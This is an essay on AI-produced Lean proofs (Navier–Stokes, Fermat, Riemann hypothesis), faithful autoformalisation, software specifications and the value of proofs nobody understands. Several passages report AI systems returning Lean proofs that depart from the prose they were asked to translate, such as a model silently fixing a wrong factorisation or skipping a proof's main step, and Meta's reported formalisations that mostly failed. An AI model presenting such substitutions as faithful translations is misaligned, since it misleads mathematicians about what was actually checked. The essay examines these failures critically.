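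Bloom replied that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked the question in two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Both versions are about writing every large enough number as a sum of powers of a few given numbers, but only the easier one allows 1 as a power. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three others, and the easier one from two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and miswrote it in 1997, in which case Aristotle proved the statement Erdős published but not the one he meant.

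A single English sentence can also have several formal versions with different answers. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where an AI agent tried problem 741, which uses the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. One calculates the share among the numbers up to N and lets N grow, but the share may keep rising and falling without settling. "Density" can therefore mean the value the share settles on, the highest level it keeps returning to (the upper density), or the lowest (the lower density). The agent disproved the version that requires the share to settle and proved the upper-density version, while the lower-density version was still open. A report that an AI system had solved problem 741 would therefore mean little without the formal statement.

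Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 unsolved Erdős problems. Comparator accepts an answer only if the theorem, and every definition it depends on, is identical to the benchmark's copy. That stops an AI system from changing the question, but the copy still has to state the problem correctly. The statements for 50 of the conjectures came from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. AI systems wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that these 18 may still contain errors, since the organisation's staff are not Lean experts, and says the organisation was looking for more reviewers.

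A formal theorem can also be weaker than the intended one because it assumes too much. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an example. On 31 July 2026 its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise the paper in Lean. Within a day the formalisation had exposed gaps in two of the paper's arguments that several separate AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But on 9 August a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the formalised main theorem still relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions.

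### From years to hours

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. The formal Kepler proof took a large team more than eleven years. By September 2026 AI systems were doing comparable work in days.

One example was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that it can, around 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean. The prose version is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

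Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how much work this would have taken under the old rule. If a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, 166 pages would take 132,800 person-hours, or more than 60 work-years. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, not the total work of all the agents. But the difference would still be very large with a much smaller factor.

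The other example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise it since 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had formalised a proof in 11 days. The formal proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Excluding generated boilerplate, it has about 10.5 million lines, according to Anthropic's more detailed account.

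The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and their only mathematical help was an occasional instruction about what to do next. They failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which and a plain-language description of each theorem.

Formal proofs are so long partly because every result they rely on must be formalised too. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points in the plane, which became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Most of the extra length came from one deep theorem that the prose proof cited without proving.

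Length doesn't make the statement harder to judge, though. To know what Claude proved, a reader needs only the final theorem and the definitions it uses, and for Fermat's Last Theorem these are elementary. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the version already in Mathlib. If Claude misdefined something in the middle of the proof, the final theorem still holds, because the kernel checked that it follows from the axioms. The mistake would matter to someone who reused that definition elsewhere. This may well happen, since Buzzard thinks people can now build on formalisations like this one.

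The Navier–Stokes theorem takes more care to read. The official problem has four versions, A to D, and settling any one counts as a solution. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In the version described in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts from rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a fluid with no outside force can blow up, which is what many people would take the question to be.

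Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians no longer need to write Lean code because AI can generate it. One reader objected that people who don't know Lean can't tell what they have formalised. Another thought a Lean proof was more likely to fail because the statement was coded wrongly than because Lean had a bug. That seems right, since anyone can accidentally leave a phrase out of a definition.

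### Two kinds of autoformalisation

A month after OpenAI's announcement, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the prose proof with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. The paper distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation, meaning the translation of prose mathematics into a formal language by an AI system.

- In the first, someone has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the AI system has to turn a prose proof into a Lean proof of it. It succeeds if Lean accepts the result without extra axioms or missing steps.
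- In the second, the AI system has to translate a whole text, including every definition, theorem and proof, without changing what any of it means.

Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true. It doesn't show that the prose proof is correct, and Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example. Take the theorem that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

They wrote a "proof" in which they factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are at least zero. The factorisation is incorrect, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. They gave it to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is at least zero on the range in question. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

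The AI system writes a Lean proof, using the prose proof as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the Lean proof still follows the reasoning in the prose. The system has to depart from the prose proof if it is wrong, and may do so even if it is right, because another route is easier. In one case, GPT-6 Astra received a correct proof about matrices and returned a shorter one that skipped its main step.

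Meta attempted the second task in spring 2026 and announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. People who knew Lean then examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems.

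### Four derivatives or five

The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are much subtler. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F of two variables that repeats in both directions and averages to zero. The lemma gives a function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. It also limits how large φ and its derivatives up to order m can be, using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

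The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves, and the question is how quickly the waves shrink as their frequency k grows. Solving for φ can make a wave larger by a factor of roughly k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to k^m. On the other hand, if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/k^(m+4). Together these give

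k × k^m × 1/k^(m+4) = 1/k³.

In two dimensions the sum over all the waves is finite if the power is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative of F and gets 1/k⁴.

The Lean code doesn't prove the estimate printed in the paper, so a reader who wants to use that estimate elsewhere can't cite the code as evidence for it. This doesn't suggest the paper is wrong, because either power is large enough and F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order.

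The second mismatch goes further, because both the result and the argument change. In a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds the effect of the pressure using only the size of the difference between their velocities. The bound in the Lean version also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound follows simply from the other. The paper cites a standard theorem, while the Lean code uses a special case that is much easier to prove, which is reasonable because everything in Lean has to be built up from the axioms.

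Bastounis and colleagues expect more mismatches, both here and in a related proof that OpenAI released at the same time. They found these two with the help of GPT-6 Astra, which took about three minutes on each, and then checked them by hand. AI can therefore help to compare a formal proof with its prose. However, they had told the model which lemma or bound to examine and that they suspected a problem. Finding every mismatch in 166 pages without such hints would be harder.

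### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can do the second kind of autoformalisation perfectly. They imagine a textbook that lists all the polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables, at least ten. The book picks one polynomial, p, and defines n to be the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, x₂, …, x₉) = 0

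has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark looks trivial, but it only makes sense if n exists. With some polynomials the equation has a solution for every n, so there is no smallest exception and r isn't a number at all. In their view, a faithful translator would then have to refuse to translate the passage. Their theorem is that no program can always tell whether n exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. The argument goes roughly like this:

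1. For any computer program, one can construct a polynomial p for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether such equations have solutions.
2. For that polynomial, n exists if and only if the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. With a halting oracle, one could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find such an input if there was one. But if the program halts on every input, the search never ends, and logicians have proved that no other method works in every case either.

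Bastounis and colleagues can make the problems harder without limit by making the definition of n more complicated. This is what they mean by saying that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

They also show how Lean can hide the difficulty. Suppose the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It always has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so there is no smallest exception. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark. Conventions like this are convenient for people who know about them, but they can easily make a formal statement mean something its author didn't intend.

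The theorem assumes that the translator must handle every text of this kind, always give an answer and never be wrong, but few people need such a translator. One that can say "I don't know whether n exists" avoids the problem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to say so. It could also ask the writer to prove that n exists, as a careful referee would, or translate the remark as "if n exists, then …". As with the halting example, working with an author who can supply a missing proof is much easier than judging every possible text unaided. Human translators couldn't meet the theorem's standard either unless they could solve problems that no program can.

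The result also doesn't explain what went wrong in practice. Noticing that Lemma 8.6 has four where the code has five didn't require deciding an undecidable question. The mismatches arose because Lean's acceptance was the only test. Meta's textbooks are better evidence that faithful translation was difficult for AI in 2026, but they show a weakness of particular systems, which later ones may not share.

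### What the mismatch affects

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct, but they take no position on whether the prose proof is correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is quite plausible and would be no reason to doubt the theorem. But the 166-page paper would then need refereeing like any other, because Lean would have checked a different proof. That matters to mathematicians trying to learn from the paper.

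Thierry Coquand, whose work on logic underlies the proof assistant Rocq, has since proposed a way to compare the two kinds of proof. In *Unit* (2026), he describes a checker that reports which definitions it had to look up at each step. A detailed prose proof also indicates when to use a definition. If the checker looks up definitions that never appear in the prose, the two arguments may have diverged, or the formal proof may just include some bookkeeping. In one case, the checker looked up definitions 3,708 times to check a single item, because different parts of the proof described the same objects in two ways. Using one description throughout reduced this to 447. Coquand says that matching reports can't rule out a different argument or a mistranslated statement, so the method gives only partial evidence.

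### Specifications for software

The formal statement about a program is called its specification, and it can fail in the same ways. To prove that a program sorts lists, one must specify both that its output is in increasing order and that the output contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

For sorting, the full specification is still shorter than a fast program. But a program that calculates income tax has to follow hundreds of rules and exceptions, and a complete specification would have to include them all. Writing it would be about as much work as writing the program, and someone who misunderstood a rule could easily make the same mistake in both. It isn't clear that anyone could write down everything people want from a web browser or a chatbot.

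Bugs also turn up in the parts that no specification covers. In 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version in Lean of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems says that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back. (A program that left the data unchanged both times would satisfy this too, so it matters that there are other theorems about the compression itself.)

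kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a tester set a Claude agent to attack the library. The tester first removed the theorems and the documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs elsewhere.

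The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so when n is the largest possible value, 2^64 − 1, adding 24 makes the total wrap around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and allowed the program to read far more data than that into them. Attackers often exploit errors of this kind to take control of a computer. The bug had been in every version of Lean 4.

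The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive includes a record of how large its contents are, and the program used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the actual file.

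Neither bug contradicts anything the agents proved, and lean-zip was much harder to attack than most software. Similarly, an earlier test of the CompCert compiler found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages but some in the unverified front end. But a proof could have prevented lean-zip's crash only if someone had thought to specify that the program must not rely on the size written in a file.

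## What a correct proof that nobody understands is good for

The day after Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true but had little idea why. Kevin Buzzard, who helped check the proof, called the situation "ridiculous" because he knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was (Hindustan Times, 2026).

Most proofs show that a theorem is true and give some understanding of why. A mathematician who checks a proof by reading it usually learns both. When a program checks the proof instead, people can know that the theorem is true without understanding why. How useful the proof is then depends on what they wanted it for.

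### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved, with the help of a computer, that four colours are enough for every map, which is known as the four-colour theorem.

Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of neighbouring countries. For each arrangement, their program found a way to shrink the map so that any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to one of the original. Every smaller map has a four-colouring, so this one does too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five colours.

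That outline is easy to follow, but the proof has too many cases for anyone to work through by hand. Appel and Haken later wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to the proof were "rather dismayed" by its length and use of computers.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko took up the case in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). His argument goes roughly like this:

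1. A traditional proof is surveyable. A mathematician can go through it and come to know the theorem by reasoning alone.
2. Nobody can go through the four-colour proof in this way.
3. We accept the part that nobody has gone through because a computer reported that it works, and experience tells us that such reports are reliable.
4. So our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, like knowledge gained from an experiment.

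Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem. Lecture slides titled *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote him as writing that anyone who accepts the theorem must change what they mean by "proof", and that our knowledge of it is subject to "the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program".

But this argument seems to apply to most long proofs. The classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred people, and anyone who uses it relies on them having done their work properly. Even a mathematician working alone relies on memory and notes. If relying on something fallible makes knowledge empirical, much of mathematics was already empirical before computers existed.

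Tyler Burge developed a reply along these lines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Suppose you are halfway through a proof and remember that you proved a lemma yesterday. You can use the lemma without adding "my memory is reliable" as a premise, because it is justified by yesterday's reasoning, which your memory has preserved. Burge thought you are likewise entitled to believe what another person tells you unless you have a reason for doubt, without first needing evidence that they are reliable. He extended this to computers that carry out reasoning for us. On this view, Appel and Haken could know the theorem by reason alone, although they could have been wrong.

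*Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* traces the idea that we may trust testimony by default back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and describes Burge's version as a dramatic extension of it. Burge's version is hardest to accept when it is applied to computers. A printout could result from careful reasoning or from a fault, and we can tell which only from empirical knowledge of how people built and tested the machine. Burge's defenders answer that the tests only establish that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and do not become part of the argument for the theorem, but it isn't obvious that this distinction is sound.

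An AI model raises a further problem, because nobody can explain step by step how it reaches an answer. Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case their program was working on and what it was doing. Some philosophers who accept Burge's view therefore base the entitlement on the proof checker, whose workings people can describe. A person can then know a theorem through the checker, even if nobody understands how the AI found the proof.

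Tymoczko and Burge both thought that people know the four-colour theorem, but disagreed about what kind of knowledge it is. Which of them is right doesn't matter much for usefulness, since engineers use empirical knowledge all the time.

Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in Rocq in 2005. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the original program but didn't explain the theorem any better. In 1998, Robin Thomas had written in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was still not fully understood, although he had helped find a simpler computer proof. Terence Tao recently said in an interview that there is still no conceptually clear proof, according to HeadTopics' summary, *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*.

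### Belief through use

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that even knowing a theorem is true depends on people reading its proof. In their account, a mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, then writes it up for referees and finally for a wider audience. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. People may find an error at any of these stages, so confidence in the proof grows gradually.

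They thought that formal proofs about computer programs could never go through this process, so program verification was bound to fail. They argued that such proofs were too long and tedious for anyone to read or pass on, so people could only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith".

Their own examples show that the social process can also fail. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and nobody found the fatal flaw for eleven years. In another case, American and Japanese topologists obtained contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group began to reconsider its proof only after a third group had supported the Americans. A proof checker would have rejected at least one of those proofs if the groups had been able to formalise them.

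A more recent dispute never ended in agreement. Quanta's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* reports that in 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, more than 500 pages long, that almost nobody could follow. Years later, two mathematicians identified what one of them called an unfixable gap. Mochizuki replied that they had not understood the work.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected at the time. In his introduction to his *Letter to the Editor*, he says De Millo and colleagues contrasted a sensible kind of engineering that ignored verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

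People can trust a formal proof that nobody has read if they trust the program that checked it, so the weakest premise today is that they must read the proof. They come to trust a checker through much the same social process, in which many people use it, write rival checkers, and find and fix its bugs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct, according to a New York Times report quoted on the blog Off the Kuff. The twelve referees of the Kepler proof needed years to become that confident.

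People also believe proofs for reasons other than having read them. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, says he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof, but not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he liked Haken's modesty about how much credit the two deserved.

### Whether mathematicians want answers

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the leading geometer William Thurston wrote about the controversy over the four-colour proof. He thought that few people had seriously doubted the theorem or the proof, and that they were unhappy because they still wanted to understand it. He compared them to someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises they didn't really want a list. For Thurston, the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand and think about mathematics, and proofs are one means of doing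 this.

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were advising one another not to enter the field, and graduate students stopped working on it. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston believed plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed the exodus on his papers, which were hard to learn from, and on his assumption that other people mainly wanted answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent about 1,200 people notes explaining how he thought about the subject.

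An AI system that publishes hundreds of correct but unreadable proofs could discourage people from working in many fields, as Thurston did in one. A hard-to-read proof can therefore harm a subject by driving away people who would have developed it, in addition to lacking the benefits of a readable proof.

Thurston had a stake in the debate. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that his essay answered an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that although Thurston might get enough understanding through informal channels, he was a mathematician "of extraordinary power" and should not assume that others could do the same. Thurston's argument also has little bearing on people outside mathematics, who may want a theorem only for what they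 can do with it.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. Flawed proofs have sometimes introduced fruitful methods, and a correct proof can lack value because nobody cares about the theorem or nobody can understand the proof. In their view, a proof that no human can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are trying to do.

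In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would end mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while they search for proofs.

This seems too strong. Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that knowing a theorem is true can be useful because it helps to prove others, and an unreadable proof provides that knowledge as well as a readable one does. Sometimes a great many results depend on a single answer.

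### A use that needs only the truth

According to Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, hundreds or even thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Their theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then X". Once we know the hypothesis is true, X follows, even if nobody can say why the hypothesis is true.

One of these results is about testing whether a number is prime. If p is a prime greater than 2, the only numbers from 1 to p − 1 whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by p are 1 and p − 1. Dividing 2^85 by 341 leaves remainder 32. The square of 32 is 1,024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1. But 32 is neither 1 nor 340, so 341 can't be prime. This check takes a few multiplications and doesn't require finding the factors, 11 and 31.

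Miller's test does this systematically:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. For 341 this gives 340, 170, 85.
2. Choose a base, such as 2, and raise it to that odd power, keeping only the remainder on division by n.
3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, the number passes. Otherwise, keep squaring, up to the power (n − 1)/2. If n − 1 turns up, the number passes.

A prime passes with every base from 1 to n − 1. Some composite numbers pass with some bases, as 2,047 = 23 × 89 does with base 2, so one has to know how many bases to try. In 1976 Gary Miller proved that fairly few are enough if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach later showed that one can stop at 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, ln n is at most about 230.26, which gives

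2 × 230.26² ≈ 106,000.

The proof applies the hypothesis to Dirichlet characters, which are functions on the whole numbers whose values repeat at regular intervals. For every odd composite n, some character other than the trivial one equals 1 at every base with which n passes. If n passed with every base up to some limit, the character would equal 1 at all of them. The generalised hypothesis implies that such a character's values at the primes balance out quickly, so it can't equal 1 for very long, and Bach's bound gives a limit on how long.

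Alpöge's proof covers these L-functions, so the test's answer is now certain without any unproved assumption. To use the test, a programmer needs only Bach's bound, not the 17 million lines.

The practical gain is modest. A deterministic polynomial-time test has existed since 2002, so the new proof adds only speed. With fast multiplication, doubling the number of digits makes Miller's test take roughly 16 times as long, compared with about 64 times for the best proved version of the 2002 method. Most people who need large primes are content to choose bases at random. For any odd composite number, at least three-quarters of all bases show that it is composite, so the chance that it passes the test with 50 random bases is below one in 10^30.

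Mathematicians have already begun to build on other AI proofs without waiting for a full explanation. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples from OpenAI's October results. One is a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Murphy used in Lean proofs about class numbers. These numbers measure how far certain number systems are from having unique factorisation. A Lean user can import a theorem much as a programmer calls a function from a library. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cited Alpöge's proof the same month he released it.

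This kind of use is limited to the theorem's exact statement. A proof about Dirichlet L-functions doesn't help with papers that assume the hypothesis for other families of functions. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to some of these, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The extension relies on three results from the literature that the Lean code takes as axioms. People or AI systems had to work with the proof's method to produce it.

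### What mathematicians found missing

In roughly the year and a half before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a Lean-checked proof of it that no human could understand. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that 20 billion unreadable tokens of Lean would not be a proof for him. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and that researchers could then divide it up and study one part at a time.

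Daniel Litt pointed out that a proof may be beyond us because it is badly explained, or because it is so complicated that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. In the first case, he expected many mathematicians to try to make sense of it with AI's help. In the second, he thought the proof would make people more confident of something they already strongly believed, but would otherwise not change their lives much.

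When the real proof arrived, Maynard said that basically nobody had doubted the hypothesis and that "we really wanted to know why it was true". He still thought the proof was worth celebrating and would bring great understanding. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had written that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them might make no sense.

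Mathematicians had also hoped that a proof would require new mathematics. Tao said in March, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, that this was part of the reason they value problems like the Riemann hypothesis. By that standard, the checkers' verdict doesn't cover most of what mathematicians wanted from a proof. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

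Being hard to read reduced the value of the Navier–Stokes proof more, because few other theorems depended on its answer. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem himself, hoped that studying how the equations break down would provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, and so perhaps better models of turbulence. Knowing only that they can break down doesn't provide those tools. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Maynard said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from OpenAI's paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting, but complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

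In 2016, the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about repeated quantum games and left a stronger version open. OpenAI's model proved the stronger version in summer 2026, starting where his paper stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the proof was correct and thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried that approach, or what else the techniques could prove. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found the answers frustrating.

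So Yuen could apparently have verified every line without getting what he wanted. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) calls proofs like this "odorless". People who write proofs tend to include hints about what matters and why they chose their route, but training a system only to produce formally correct proofs doesn't specifically reward including such hints.

### How understanding can follow

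A badly explained proof can still lead people to a better one. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says the zeta function has no zeros beyond a fixed boundary to the right of the line where Riemann expected them. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the papers "horribly written" and said any journal would have rejected them at once. A few weeks later he said he had reduced the 49-page argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

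Half a page can't contain all the details, and Radziwiłł had a head start because he and Alexander Dunn had earlier developed techniques that contributed to the work (kwnorton, *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, 2026). But mathematicians usually communicate this way. Thurston observed that experts in the same subfield can often explain a major proof to one another in minutes, although the paper takes hours or days to read.

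Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine had a similar experience. In August he tried to read a paper by Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and gave up after two hours because it was too complicated. This was probably the paper Alpöge and R. Furman posted that month, which proves that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros are simple and lie on the line Riemann predicted. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of that result, which Lamzouri posted in September, and a slightly stronger result, which Knausgård posted in October. Knowing that a statement is true, and roughly which tools can prove it, makes it much less risky to spend weeks looking for a better proof.

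The Riemann proof soon became shorter. Alpöge had written that a prose version came to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure, but on 23 November he said it had been a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He had predicted in his announcement that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", as Zvi quotes him. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions of the Lean proof, which Claude had written. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Both passed independent checks.

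ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how they did it. Volunteers had already tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8% of the code and the result never compiled. Sernau and Claude expanded the definitions to turn the proof into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the boundaries between files, and then packed it up again. They also replaced some parts with new arguments. They could try any change safely because Lean would reject a version that no longer proved the theorem. An unreadable proof is therefore a much better starting point if a program can check it.

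This suggests that the original was long mostly because of how Claude wrote it, and that it therefore belongs largely to Litt's first case. But 76,000 lines of Lean are still a lot, and according to the notes released with the short version, no mathematician had read it all the way through.

People have also started to explain the ideas. Alpöge began with a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. This works because a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. Stepanov used derivatives to control the repeats, and nobody knew how to do the same with whole numbers, which have no derivatives. The new proof instead uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude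 worked out how long the chain should be.

Michael Rubinstein, who had also helped to check the proof, published a guide to it. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long, but a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide didn't prove. His later account breaks the argument into 15 steps. One of the argument's main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Ordinary numbers show why this is useful, since a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0.

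In *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Bartosz Naskręcki divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it. The estimate limits how far certain sums over the primes can rise. Naskręcki has also prepared a 1,155-page version in ordinary mathematical language, and another project has produced one of 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody has yet reviewed either version in full.

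On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, written with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that Holtz considers a weighted sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If the hypothesis were false, a zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing above a certain limit. So if the sum stays below the limit, the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can follow this part using results they knew before November. The hard part is proving that the sum stays below the limit, and for that the note relies on the Lean proof.

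## Prose proofs, research proposals and other work no program can check

Suppose an AI system gives a mathematician a lemma with a prose proof that no program can check. If the lemma is right, using it will save 20 days of work. If it is wrong, the mathematician will waste 5 days before finding out. Call the gain V, the loss L and the chance that the lemma is right p. On average, using the lemma without checking it pays when

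pV > (1 − p)L,

which is the same as p > L/(V + L). Here the threshold is 5/25, or one in five. A lemma with an even chance of being right is therefore well worth trying, although nobody can tell whether it is right.

To be useful, a solution only has to be likely enough to be right, and how likely depends on the stakes. So the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that a solution is useful only if we can tell that it is right, is too strong. The premise is nearly true when a wrong solution would do much more harm than a right one would do good. If other people will build on the lemma, and would lose 380 days in total if it were wrong, the required probability that it is right rises to 95%.

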